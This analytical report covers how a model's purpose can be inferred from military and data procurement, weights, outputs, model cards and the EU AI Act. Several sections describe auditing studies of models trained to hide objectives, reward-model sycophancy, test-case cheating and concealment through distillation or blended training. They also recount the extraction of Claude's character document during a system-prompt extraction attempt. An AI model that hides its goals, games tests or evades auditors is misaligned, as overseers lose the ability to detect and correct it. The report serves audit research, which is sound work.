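Some of the complaints match the later requests. The articles described China's underwater sensors as inadequate and said the military had trouble combining data from different sensors, and the PLA then asked companies for help with both. Because the articles were written for Chinese specialists, the match is some evidence that the requests reflected real needs. The evidence would be stronger if different people had interpreted the articles and the requests, but Bresnick worked on both studies.

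### The same model for clinics and cyberattack practice

More recent requests often name the model the PLA wants to use. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe a March 2025 notice in which a military unit in Anhui Province asked for a cyber range, a closed network where people practise attacking and defending computers. The range had to work with DeepSeek's model and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

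Two committees of the US House of Representatives found similar notices while investigating Chinese AI models. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) reports that one notice asked for either DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen to help write medical records and support doctors' decisions. An analyst who learned only that a military unit runs DeepSeek couldn't tell whether the unit was treating patients or practising cyberattacks. The choice of model is about equally likely in either case, so nearly all the evidence about intentions comes from the task. These notices are the clearest support in the purchasing records for the claim that a model's purpose reveals more than how it was built.

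Even a purchase record that states a task doesn't show whether the system was later used for it. The committees didn't identify any live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed chips between 2023 and 2026, but they couldn't tell how widely the PLA uses such chips.

An army can also benefit from AI models without buying them. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Chinese researchers had used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI for defence. An analyst who looked only for purchases of Chinese models could miss this use.

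CSET's *Letter from the Director* (2026) describes purchasing records as a way to assess what China will do before it does it. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* discusses the PLA's procurement requests alongside a military parade in September 2025, where the PLA displayed unmanned vehicles, drones and autonomous combat aircraft designed to fly with piloted jets. The parade is consistent with an army investing in AI, but it is a poor test of whether the requests predict what China will do. None of the requests from 2023 and 2024 was for a major weapons system, and the PLA must have begun designing the largest of these machines before it published most of the requests. A better test would follow particular requests to see whether a product entered service.

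### How developers order training material

AI companies also have to tell suppliers what they want. For years they paid people mainly to label pictures and rate chatbots' answers. They now buy harder material, which Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) divides into tasks, environments and verifiers. A task is something for the model to do, and an environment is where it does it, such as a working copy of an accounting program. A verifier is a program or set of rules that checks the result.

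Computer code is easy to check because a program can run it. Law, finance and advertising have no such automatic test, so developers pay professionals to write rubrics, which list what a good answer must contain. ifeng's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) describes a project at Mercor, a San Francisco company that supplies training data, in which several hundred people wrote questions, ideal answers and detailed rubrics. Each task took several hours.

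Suppose a developer wants a model to review leases. A lawyer writes a lease with a hidden problem, then writes a rubric for marking the model's answers. Finding the problem earns 5 points, suggesting a better clause earns 3, and citing a law that doesn't exist loses 4. An answer that finds and fixes the problem scores 8, but the score drops to 1 if the answer finds the problem and cites an invented law instead of fixing it. In reinforcement learning, a second model can use the rubric to score thousands of attempts.

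The lawyer can't write this rubric without knowing the fine-tuning target, so an order for training material nearly always states one. The penalty also shows that the buyer worries about invented laws. A rival that obtained the finished tasks could also train on them, as it could with the K2 Team's datasets.

Such material is so expensive that few companies would order it just to mislead a competitor. According to Huxiu, a record of a user's behaviour can cost 1,000 to 3,000 yuan. At that price, 10,000 records would cost 10 to 30 million yuan, or roughly $1.5 million to $4.4 million.

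Analysts can still misread an order even when nobody means to deceive them. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) reports that some Chinese data companies sell material closely related to well-known benchmarks, which raises models' scores. A developer that buys coding tasks may therefore want a model that codes better, or just a higher ranking. Large buyers also test a supplier's data by training with and without it, and reject suppliers whose data doesn't help, so a first order may be only a trial, as with the PLA's small contracts.

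A stated target also doesn't guarantee that training will produce the skill. Huxiu's first article notes that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming tasks, and that a check of 138 of its tasks found serious faults in 59.4 per cent. A model trained on tasks with similar faults could learn to satisfy a bad verifier instead of writing good code.

### Job advertisements and leaked instructions

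Job advertisements for training work are public and usually name a profession. Novaknown's *China's Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026) describes two platforms, Alibaba's Siriser and ByteDance's Xpert, that recruit teachers, engineers, architects, writers and other professionals. They pay 100 to 500 yuan for tasks such as drafting legal advice or assessing a company's profits.

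A rival can infer from this that both companies want models that do professional work, but almost every large developer wants that. Advertisements for so many professions don't show which profession matters most. An advertisement for a rare specialism would reveal more, although the company might be either developing a skill or testing for a danger, as with red-team hires.

Advertisements from data suppliers also often don't name the customer. One of the writers on the Mercor project, whom ifeng calls Katya, had first seen an advertisement for copywriting. Managers called the customer only "the client" and never told her what the project was for. It stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor later announced that it was cancelled. A rival reading the advertisement would have learned that some developer wanted better copywriting, but not which developer it was or that the project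 had been cancelled.

Leaked instructions can reveal which company a data supplier is working for. Business Insider reported in June 2025 that Scale AI, another data supplier, had left project documents for Google, Meta and xAI open to anyone who had the link. Google's documents included manuals for improving its chatbot Bard, which described Bard's difficulty with complex questions and how contractors should fix it. By then Google had renamed the chatbot and released several newer models, so the information was of little use to a rival.

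OpenAI's work with bankers is a better test of whether contractors' documents can predict a product. In October 2025, Bloomberg reported from documents it had seen that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models. An obvious inference was that OpenAI wanted to automate the work of junior bankers. That December it released GPT-5.2 and advertised the model's score of 68.4 per cent, up from 59.1, on an internal test of spreadsheet tasks for junior investment bankers.

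OpenAI's announcement confirmed the inference about its aim, but it doesn't show that the bankers' work caused the improvement, especially as GPT-5.2 was better at many other things too. The prediction was fairly easy, since AI companies had been talking about office work for years. The documents were more useful for showing which office job OpenAI was willing to spend money on.

### The Mercor breach

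In March 2026 hackers reached Mercor through LiteLLM, a free program that connects other software to AI services. A group called TeamPCP had obtained a LiteLLM developer's credentials and used them to publish two infected versions on 27 March. The infected versions collected passwords and access keys. They were available for only about 40 minutes, but many companies download LiteLLM automatically.

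Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reported that Mercor's customers included Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and that another group, Lapsus$, claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. Lapsus$ published samples that appeared to include workplace messages, support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor didn't answer Nolan's questions about the group's claims. There were also unconfirmed reports that the hackers had taken customers' datasets and details of their secret projects.

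Meta suspended its work with Mercor. A Meta spokesman confirmed the pause and said the company was investigating, according to a news report reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors' data handling*. OpenAI also investigated but continued its projects. Meta's pause was still in force in July, according to 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026).

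The size of the theft doesn't show whether it included training secrets. Drawing on court filings and the hackers' claims, The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) lists 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of interview videos and identity documents. The list totals slightly more than four terabytes and has no separate entry for customers' training material. But that material could easily be among the other files, because text takes up little space. If a task and its rubric fill 20 kilobytes, 50,000 of them would fit in one gigabyte.

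It is also unclear how much such material would help a competitor. The Next Web thinks the greatest danger was to methods, such as how developers select data and instruct the people who label it, because these are harder to copy than a dataset. If that is right, a rival would gain more from the methods of Mercor's customers than from a list of the skills they wanted, most of which it could guess. A rubric might be useful straight away, but tasks might not be, because developers tend to choose ones that suit their own models, and these may be too hard for a weaker model to learn from. Most of this material would be useless to someone who wanted to misuse a model, although instructions for safety training could show where its refusals are weak.

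### Suppliers with rival customers

Rivals may also learn about each other through a shared supplier. According to 茄子, Mercor earned $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91 per cent of it from developers of large AI models. Such a supplier sees which skills several competitors are paying for and can offer similar material to others without copying anyone's files.

American suppliers also work for Chinese developers. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites an estimate by Forbes that the six largest Chinese AI laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies. Some of those companies also sell environments, but nobody has published a separate figure for those sales. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on China complained in a joint report that American companies were helping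 to supply training data for Chinese models.

Osawa, in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*, reports that Mercor planned to open an office in Asia and was seeking Chinese developers as customers. The founders of two competitors, Micro1 and Scale AI, criticised Mercor's sales to Chinese customers, though they had a commercial reason to do so. Куликова, in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, reports that Mercor's chief executive denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

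A supplier can keep every customer's files separate and still pass on what it has learned from their orders. If three developers order training environments for tax accounting, the supplier has good reason to build another and offer it for sale. A Chinese buyer who sees it in the catalogue can guess that someone is training models to do tax work, and can buy much of what it needs to do the same.

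## Whether a model's purpose can be read from its weights or behaviour

A purchase order records what a developer wanted before training began. It may be possible to infer the same thing from the finished model's weights or answers. If so, a developer that publishes the weights also discloses their purpose, even if the model card omits it. This matters most to an overseer checking a developer's account and to an analyst who has a model but no account of it. A rival could use the same techniques to learn what the developer was training for.

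Researchers usually study this question by training a model towards a secret goal and asking people or AI agents to find it. Because the researchers know the goal, they can count the successes, but a planted goal may be easier to find than one that emerges from ordinary training.

### Anthropic's auditing game

In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known experiment of this kind, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave a model the secret objective of doing whatever earns a high score from the reward models used in training.

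Marks and colleagues first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 biases that reward models supposedly have. One of these, which Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) quote in *Diff Mining*, is a preference for recipes with chocolate, even when it is completely inappropriate. Marks and colleagues then trained the model to act on most of the biases. It also began to act on others it had only read about, which suggested that it had learned the general objective as well as a list of habits. Finally, they trained it not to reveal the objective when asked.

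Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and failed.

The successful teams searched the training data and used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable ideas. They also had the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, because it had learned to conceal its objective only when answering as the assistant.

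The experiment can't separate the effect of having the weights from the effect of having the training data, though its result is often taken as evidence that a model's purpose can be read from its weights. The data included documents about the biases of reward models, which come close to stating the objective outright, and an outsider who downloads a model seldom gets its training data too. Only one team had less access, so it is also hard to say how much of its failure was due to that.

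### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

An outsider without the training data may still have an earlier version of the model. Fine-tuning changes a model only slightly, so subtracting the earlier version from the later one removes most of what they share. Researchers call this model diffing.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed that a simple subtraction can reveal a lot about a model's fine-tuning. They ran the model as it was before and after fine-tuning on the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. At each token they recorded the middle layer's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They subtracted the earlier model's activations from the later model's and averaged the differences over all the texts.

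The researchers interpreted the average difference in two ways. First, they translated it into the words it most resembled, which included "stocks", "investments" and "high" for a model trained on risky financial advice. Second, they added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations while it generated text. A model trained on false facts about baking then responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with something like a cake recipe. The method even worked on a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers.

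Minder and colleagues then gave these results to an AI agent, which had to work out what each of 33 models had been fine-tuned for. The agent could also query both versions a limited number of times. A second model graded the agent's answers from 1 to 5.

| What the agent had | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Activation results, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Activation results, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
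| No activation results, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

To earn a grade of 2 on the baking model, the agent only had to say that the training concerned baking, while higher grades required it to name particular false facts. The traces are therefore good evidence of a model's subject but weaker evidence of what the developer wanted it to do with that subject. The subject may be enough for an analyst trying to learn whether a model is for medicine or weapons.

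The comparison can also use an older version than the one immediately before fine-tuning. When Minder and colleagues compared some of the models with ancestors that hadn't yet been trained to chat, the agent did about as well. This makes the method practical for studying models fine-tuned from public ones. If an analyst obtained the weights of a Chinese army tool based on DeepSeek's model, for example, they could download the ancestor for free. The K2 Team made comparison even easier by publishing its checkpoints.

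### When the traces fade

The traces seem to come from overfitting. If every training document is about cake, a model can predict them slightly better by always giving cake-related words a higher probability. When Minder and colleagues removed the average difference from the activations, the models became worse at predicting their training documents, and two of the three they tested became better at predicting ordinary web text.

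This explanation implies that more varied training should leave weaker traces. Adding one unrelated document for every ten about the target subject made the traces much fainter, and with equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade never rose above 2. The added documents also made one of the models learn the false facts less well. Mixing was less effective at hiding the traces in models trained on bad financial, medical or sporting advice. Ordinary chat training, which covers thousands of subjects, left little or no trace.

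Kocher and colleagues recovered much of the lost signal by comparing scores instead of activations. Before a language model chooses its next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a token's probability rises exponentially with its score. Suppose that after "The weather today is", a model gives "sunny" a score of 8 and "cake" a score of 1. If those were the only choices, it would write "cake" about once in 1,100 attempts. After fine-tuning on baking, "sunny" scores 8.1 and "cake" 3.5, so it would write "cake" about once in 100. Someone reading the model's answers would probably not notice the change, but someone comparing the scores would see that "cake" rose by 2.5 and "sunny" by only 0.1.

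Their method lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each point in a set of ordinary texts, then counts which tokens are listed most often. It needs the first 30 tokens of about 1,000 texts. It beat the activation method at every mixture they tried, up to two unrelated documents for each one on the target subject. On an open copy of Marks's model, a single pass turned up words related to at least a third of the 52 biases, including "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language) and the names of several chemical elements.

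Kocher and colleagues already had the list of biases when they matched words to it. An auditor without the list would see "chocolate" but would still have to ask the model about recipes to find out what it does with chocolate. The words that surface also depend on the texts used. Colour words appeared only when the texts included Spanish, because one of the biases concerned colours in Spanish answers.

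A model trained for two things at once can still reveal both. Kocher and colleagues took a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking and about comments in computer code, and grouped the raised tokens that tended to rise together. Baking and coding formed separate groups. A third group consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the artificial training documents. Those fragments are a clue to how the developer made its data, so the same comparison can reveal method as well as purpose.

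Other researchers are trying to recover more of the training method from weights. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, estimate how much of a model's fine-tuning data came from each of several sources. They build a series of models between the version before fine-tuning and the final one, and test at each step which source's examples would push the weights in the direction that training moved them. For BERT, a small language model from 2018, their estimates of each source's share were off by about 5 percentage points on average, compared with 15 for assuming equal shares. For GPT-2 the error was about 10 points. The method requires the earlier model and samples from all the candidate sources, so it can't uncover a source that nobody suspected. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) aims to find data that works as well for fine-tuning as the original, which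 would interest a rival more. It also requires the starting weights.

### Hiding a purpose by training differently

Two models can behave alike but differ greatly in how easily an auditor can tell what they were trained to do. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models, each to have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about cake, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military conversations. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

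One of their tests used an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On average it led an investigator to the right quirk 41.1 per cent of the time. When the researchers blended the quirk into a normal stage of post-training instead of adding it afterwards, it did so only 10.8 per cent of the time. Blending is closer to what a large developer does when it wants a general model to have a certain skill, so success rates for such models would probably be lower than in earlier experiments.

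Distillation also hid the quirks well. When Szablewski and colleagues trained a model on the answers of a quirky model from a different family, the oracle's success rate averaged 16.3 per cent. They suggest that the second model learns the behaviour without the odd style of the original training documents. A developer that wanted to conceal a model's purpose could cheaply do the same and publish only the second model. Weights are harder to falsify than a model card, but a developer who knows what auditors look for could still hide a purpose from them.

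Mixing in unrelated data gave less consistent results than Minder and colleagues had found. In eight comparisons using the oracle, it made the quirk harder to find in two, easier in two, and made little difference in four. The models had only about a billion weights each, and a preference for Italian food is very different from a military purpose. Still, the disagreement is a reason not to assume that a developer's ordinary, varied data will hide a model's purpose, or that it won't.

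A clear difference between two versions of a model can be misleading. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that some tools report a feature as new when fine-tuning has only changed how the model represents an old one. Finding a feature for "confessing previous faults" only in the later model wouldn't establish that the model uses it. An analyst should treat such a finding as a lead to test with questions.

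### When there is no earlier version

Szablewski and colleagues found that the best results generally depended on having another version of the model to compare with, which outsiders often lack for the most advanced models. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well an AI investigator does without this comparison. They made 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, training each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or trying to make users emotionally attached. They instilled each behaviour with either documents describing it or conversations demonstrating it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to admit it.

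The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could make ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent without looking inside the model. It dropped the chat format and had the model continue many different pieces of raw text, some of which drew out what the model had learned.

Tools that examined the activations raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and with the weaker form of concealment. On models trained on demonstrations and with the stronger form, no tool of either kind beat conversation by more than 2.1 points, and the average success rate across tools was 22.2 per cent.

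Some failures were due to the investigator. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the known test cases. A sparse autoencoder found features about the format of competitive programming problems, which was a good hint, but the investigator kept using generic questions about puzzles. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, was a small model even in 2025, so a stronger one might get more from the same tools.

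Another approach is to train the model to describe what it has learned. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, fine-tuned many copies of a base model to have known behaviours, then trained a small add-on that made the copies report those behaviours. The add-on also worked on copies trained in quite different ways, and it gave the best results on AuditBench at the time. An auditor can use it only on models built from the same base model.

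But its reports aren't always true. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, found that it missed some behaviours and consistently reported wrong ones in their place. Their version detected all seven behaviours they planted, with about half as many false reports. It needs the dataset the model was trained on, though, so an overseer with a right to inspect training data could use it but most analysts couldn't. The overseer might still learn something new, because some of the models had become harmful in ways no one would have expected from the data alone.

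### What the outputs give away

Most people can only read what a model writes. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared pairs of models by sending both the same 1,000 prompts from real users, having a third model list the differences between their answers to each prompt, and grouping the differences that recurred.

This method was enough to reveal that a model trained on risky financial advice gave harmful advice. The difference appeared in only 3.4 per cent of a further 500 prompts, but in every such case the fine-tuned model gave the harmful answer. The method failed on a model trained to assume that its user was a woman. Few of the prompts could bring out the assumption, and the model's answers never stated it. The researchers instead found side effects of the fine-tuning, such as shorter and less detailed answers.

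More prompts would help only up to a point. A behaviour that appears in one answer in 1,000 has about a 63 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 prompts (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and a single example is easy to overlook. A narrow purpose may never show in ordinary use, so an analyst has to suspect it to know what to ask. Kempf and colleagues compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found that the newer one used tables in 13.9 per cent of its answers, up from 0.7 per cent. A rival could learn from this that Google had changed the model's style, but would learn little about why.

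Richard Weiss, a user of Claude Opus 4.5, recovered far more than this from outputs alone. On the day the model was released in November 2025, he was trying to extract its system message, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (Willison, 2025) recounts that the model sometimes included a section called "soul_overview", which seemed too specific to be invented. Weiss regenerated the response ten times and got the same text each time, apart from one missing parenthetical remark. The document was about 14,000 tokens long and described the character and values that Anthropic wanted Claude to have.

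A model can repeat a fabrication consistently, so the repetition suggested that the text was real but didn't prove it. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, didn't report the story until Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed it on 2 December. She wrote that the text was based on a real document and that "we did train Claude on it", including in supervised learning, which is training on examples. She added that the extracted versions weren't always completely accurate but most were "pretty faithful". The version that Anthropic published the following month had more than 35,000 tokens (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new constitution*). Anthropic was still revising the document in December, so the difference in length doesn't show how much Weiss had missed.

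The document's existence probably surprised rivals more than the values in it. The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude’s character* described Anthropic's approach as apparently unique in the industry. If so, the leak revealed a method of writing a long prose description of a character and training the model on it. The recovered text hinted that Anthropic had done this, and Askell's statement confirmed it.

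Few purposes are likely to leak as completely as Claude's did. Claude could reproduce a description of its intended character because Anthropic had trained it on one. A model rewarded for passing software tests has no such text to reproduce, although its programming skill makes its purpose clear enough. In AuditBench, models trained on descriptions of a behaviour were easier to investigate than those trained on demonstrations, which fits this explanation.

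### What architecture alone reveals

Anyone who can run a set of weights also knows the architecture, because the weights are useless without it. But a language model's architecture usually reveals very little about its purpose. The models in AuditBench's main set have 14 different behaviours but share the same architecture, so an auditor who knew only the architecture would have a one-in-14 chance of picking the right behaviour, even with the full list.

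Knowing that a model accepts images narrows down its purpose only a little. Minder and colleagues examined three models that other researchers had adapted from the same small model for text and images. One was for medical images, one for food and one for pictures of the Earth's surface taken from above. The architecture showed that all three could process images, but not which kind each was meant for. Their responses sometimes revealed this. When Minder and colleagues wrote "Tell me about this image" without attaching one, the original model usually pointed out that the image was missing, while the adapted models often described the kind of picture they had been trained on.

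A model's purpose is easier to infer when its inputs and outputs are specialised. Prithvi, a model that NASA and IBM released in 2023, takes satellite images in six bands of light, three of them infrared. An engineer who saw that input would guess that the model was for observing the Earth, but couldn't tell whether its owner wanted to map floods, monitor crops or look for military vehicles. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is easier to identify because its network is built to take in protein sequences and produce the positions of atoms. Its design still doesn't reveal whether a user wants to develop a medicine or a toxin.

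Size can reveal the device that a model has to fit, as the small vocabulary of K2's smallest model did. The larger version of Google's first Gemini Nano had 3.25 billion weights. At four bits each, they take up about 1.6 gigabytes, which a good phone can hold in memory. K2's largest model takes up more than 400 times as much and needs a rack of specialised chips. But a model small enough for a phone is also small enough for a camera, a car or a drone, so an analyst can infer from its size where it could run more reliably than what it would do there. Small size and an input for infrared video would together suggest more about a model's purpose than either would alone, but they wouldn't settle it, because a drone that searches for lost hikers needs both.

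## What model cards and laws make developers say about purpose

If a developer gave a full and honest account of a model's purpose, nobody would need to infer it from the model's weights or answers. Most large developers publish a model card that gives part of this account, and the European Union and California now require some of the information in it. Lawmakers wrote these rules mainly for overseers and customers, but rival developers, would-be misusers and intelligence analysts can also read whatever becomes public.

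### The first model cards

The idea of a standard document comes from Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) proposed that every released model come with one or two pages of documentation. The researchers were worried about unfair errors. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and further tests showed that such systems made more mistakes with darker-skinned women. Buyers could not foresee this because the systems came with very little information about how well they worked for different people.

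One of the card's nine sections, "Intended Use", explains why the developer created the model, who should use it and which uses to avoid. The sample card for a smile detector suggests using it to find smiling photos in a collection, but warns against using it to detect emotions, because the people who labelled the training pictures recorded only whether somebody appeared to be smiling.

Mitchell and colleagues asked for less detail about method. A model card names the type of network, but a company doesn't have to "reveal proprietary training techniques", and it can keep its description of the training data to a minimum if it can't share more.

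Warning labels on food and toys inspired part of the "Intended Use" section, which has the same limits as a label. A customer can learn from it what the product is good for, but not what the developer hopes to achieve, and the developer can define the use as broadly as it likes. Even a broad definition is informative for a smile detector, but for a general-purpose language model, "a helpful assistant" would satisfy the section without revealing anything about the developer's plans.

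### What OpenAI withheld about GPT-4

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the number of weights (175 billion), the number of layers (96) and the share of training text from each source. Its technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, is about 100 pages long and gives none of these figures. OpenAI disclosed only that GPT-4 was a transformer, the standard design for language models, trained to predict the next token on public and licensed data and then adjusted using human feedback. The company cited competition and safety as its reasons for withholding the rest. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time.

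OpenAI disclosed much more about tests. It published exam scores, a list of the dangers that more than 50 outside experts had looked for, and some of the prompts that had drawn harmful answers from an early version. It also asked forecasters how the launch might speed up its rivals. They predicted that waiting six more months and announcing the model more quietly would reduce the effect. OpenAI added that a quiet announcement doesn't help much when people can try a striking new ability themselves, which is roughly what happened with o1 the following year.

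Rivals took longer to match GPT-4 than they did to match o1. Google announced Gemini Ultra, which had comparable scores, almost nine months after GPT-4's release, and Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus after nearly a year. In July 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis published what it believed was GPT-4's design, a network of about 1.8 trillion weights. If that was accurate, the architecture stayed secret for only four months, and knowing it didn't let anyone catch up quickly. Secrecy about the rest of the method may have mattered more. But GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, so rivals would have needed time to get the chips even if they had known the full method.

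### Three developers' documents in 2026

The largest developers still write more about purpose and tests than about method. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) two days after Anthropic published its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Google splits its information between short model cards, such as Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* and *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), and longer reports, such as the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

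| Item | Anthropic (Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1) | OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra) | Google (recent Gemini models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim of training | An assistant with the values in Claude's constitution | Reasoning before answering, and following OpenAI's policies | Gemini 3.7 Flash: better reasoning, and agents that understand video |
| Training data | Web pages, public and private datasets, text from other models | "Diverse datasets", filtered to reduce personal information | Gemini 3.1 Pro: a reference to an older card |
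| Architecture | Not in the section on training | Not in the section on training | Gemini 3.1 Pro: a reference to an older card |
| Dangers tested | Weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, misaligned behaviour | Cyberattacks, misaligned behaviour, evasion of safeguards, harm to teenagers | Gemini 4 Argon: weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control |

The older card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), describes the model as a sparse mixture of experts, a network that uses only some of its weights for each token. Many large models have this design, so disclosing it reveals nothing about purpose and helps a rival little. Anthropic discloses even less. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the architecture, number of weights, training data and methods of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as undisclosed.

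OpenAI's paragraph on how Astra learned to reason is almost the same as the one in the o1 system card. In September 2024, a rival could use that paragraph to decide which approach to fund. Two years later, every large developer trains models this way, so rivals learn nothing useful from it.

The test results contain more interesting details of method. OpenAI attributes Astra's resistance to malicious instructions to training against GPT-Red, an AI agent that attacks other models. In one test of resistance, half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training, to check that the model hadn't just learned to recognise GPT-Red's attacks. On a test of instructions hidden in web pages and other outside material, Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of attacks, up from 96.23, which cuts the failures to about an eighteenth. These disclosures give rivals a technique and evidence that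 it works. Anthropic similarly reviews its training data in the chapter on alignment, under headings about practice environments for computer use and about models that cheat in them.

All three companies say they want much the same thing, a capable assistant that reasons well and avoids harm. The most distinctive disclosures are two documents that describe in detail how a model should behave: Claude's constitution, which Anthropic refers to, and the Model Spec, which OpenAI refers to.

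### The wider pattern

Most of the industry seems to behave like these three companies. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual study run with researchers at other universities, scored 13 developers on 100 items and gave them an average of 41, down from 58 a year earlier. The fall may be partly because the researchers replaced some items and made others harder to satisfy, but some companies also withdrew information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed in 2024 how much computing it used for training but no longer does.

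*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that companies are most secretive about training data, computing power, how people use their models and what effects the models have. They usually publish test results, but often without enough detail to repeat the tests. Six of the 13 companies it scored, including Google and OpenAI, got zero for basic facts about their models, such as size and architecture.

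Publishing weights doesn't guarantee good documentation. Anyone can download DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models, but the companies scored 32 and 26, while IBM scored 95. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses, including IBM, earned about five times as many points as the rest for information on data, labour and computing. Business customers presumably ask for this information, and these companies may have fewer secrets worth protecting. Commercial pressure seems to explain more of the secrecy about how models are built than fear of misuse does.

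The index records whether a company discloses something, not how much a reader learns from it. A company could earn the point for intended uses with a sentence that applies to any chatbot.

### Two files under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them for regulators (Annex XI) and for companies that build products on them (Annex XII). Both annexes cover the model's intended tasks, rules for acceptable use, architecture, number of weights and the origin of its training data. Only Annex XI also covers the training methods, the reasons for the main design choices and what the model is "designed to optimise for". If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, a category for the most capable models, the documentation for regulators must also describe the developer's tests and red-teaming.

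A company that builds a tutoring app is entitled to know that the model is a transformer and suits educational use, but not that training rewarded the model for high ratings from users. A tutor trained this way might praise wrong answers, so the optimisation target would be far more useful to the company than the architecture.

This doesn't show that lawmakers thought the target was the more sensitive of the two. Annex XII omits the whole item that covers the target and training methods, so they may have wanted only to protect the methods.

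The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Oliver and Bommasani) explains how to comply and includes a form with boxes that show who may see each answer. The form recommends about 20 words on architecture, 200 on intended uses and 400 on the training process, including the optimisation target. Developers give the exact number of weights only to the EU's AI Office. National authorities and other companies get a range, such as 100 to 500 billion.

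Developers must give companies their part of the file without waiting for a regulator's permission, and should normally answer further questions within 14 days. Regulators see their part only if the AI Office asks for it. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, and cover only what is strictly necessary for the task. Article 78 of the Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and keep the information secure. The public has no right to either part, though the code encourages developers to consider publishing some of it. Developers must also keep old versions for ten years, so an overseer could check whether a model's stated aim had changed.

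A rival could get the companies' file by building a product on the model, but it would learn little from 20 words on architecture. That may be one reason the form requires so few.

The form also lets developers reveal very little about purpose. Under "Intended uses", a developer can list either the uses it intends or the ones it forbids, so it can fill in the box with only forbidden uses. The sample answer for the training process describes a model that learns to predict the next word and then trains on human preferences, "to align the model with human values". That description would fit nearly every chatbot of the past few years, so a regulator would learn little from it about how the developer's model differs from its competitors'.

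The Act exempts developers from keeping these files if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its weights, architecture and usage information public, unless the model poses systemic risk. An exempt developer has to publish the architecture but doesn't have to record what the model optimises for.

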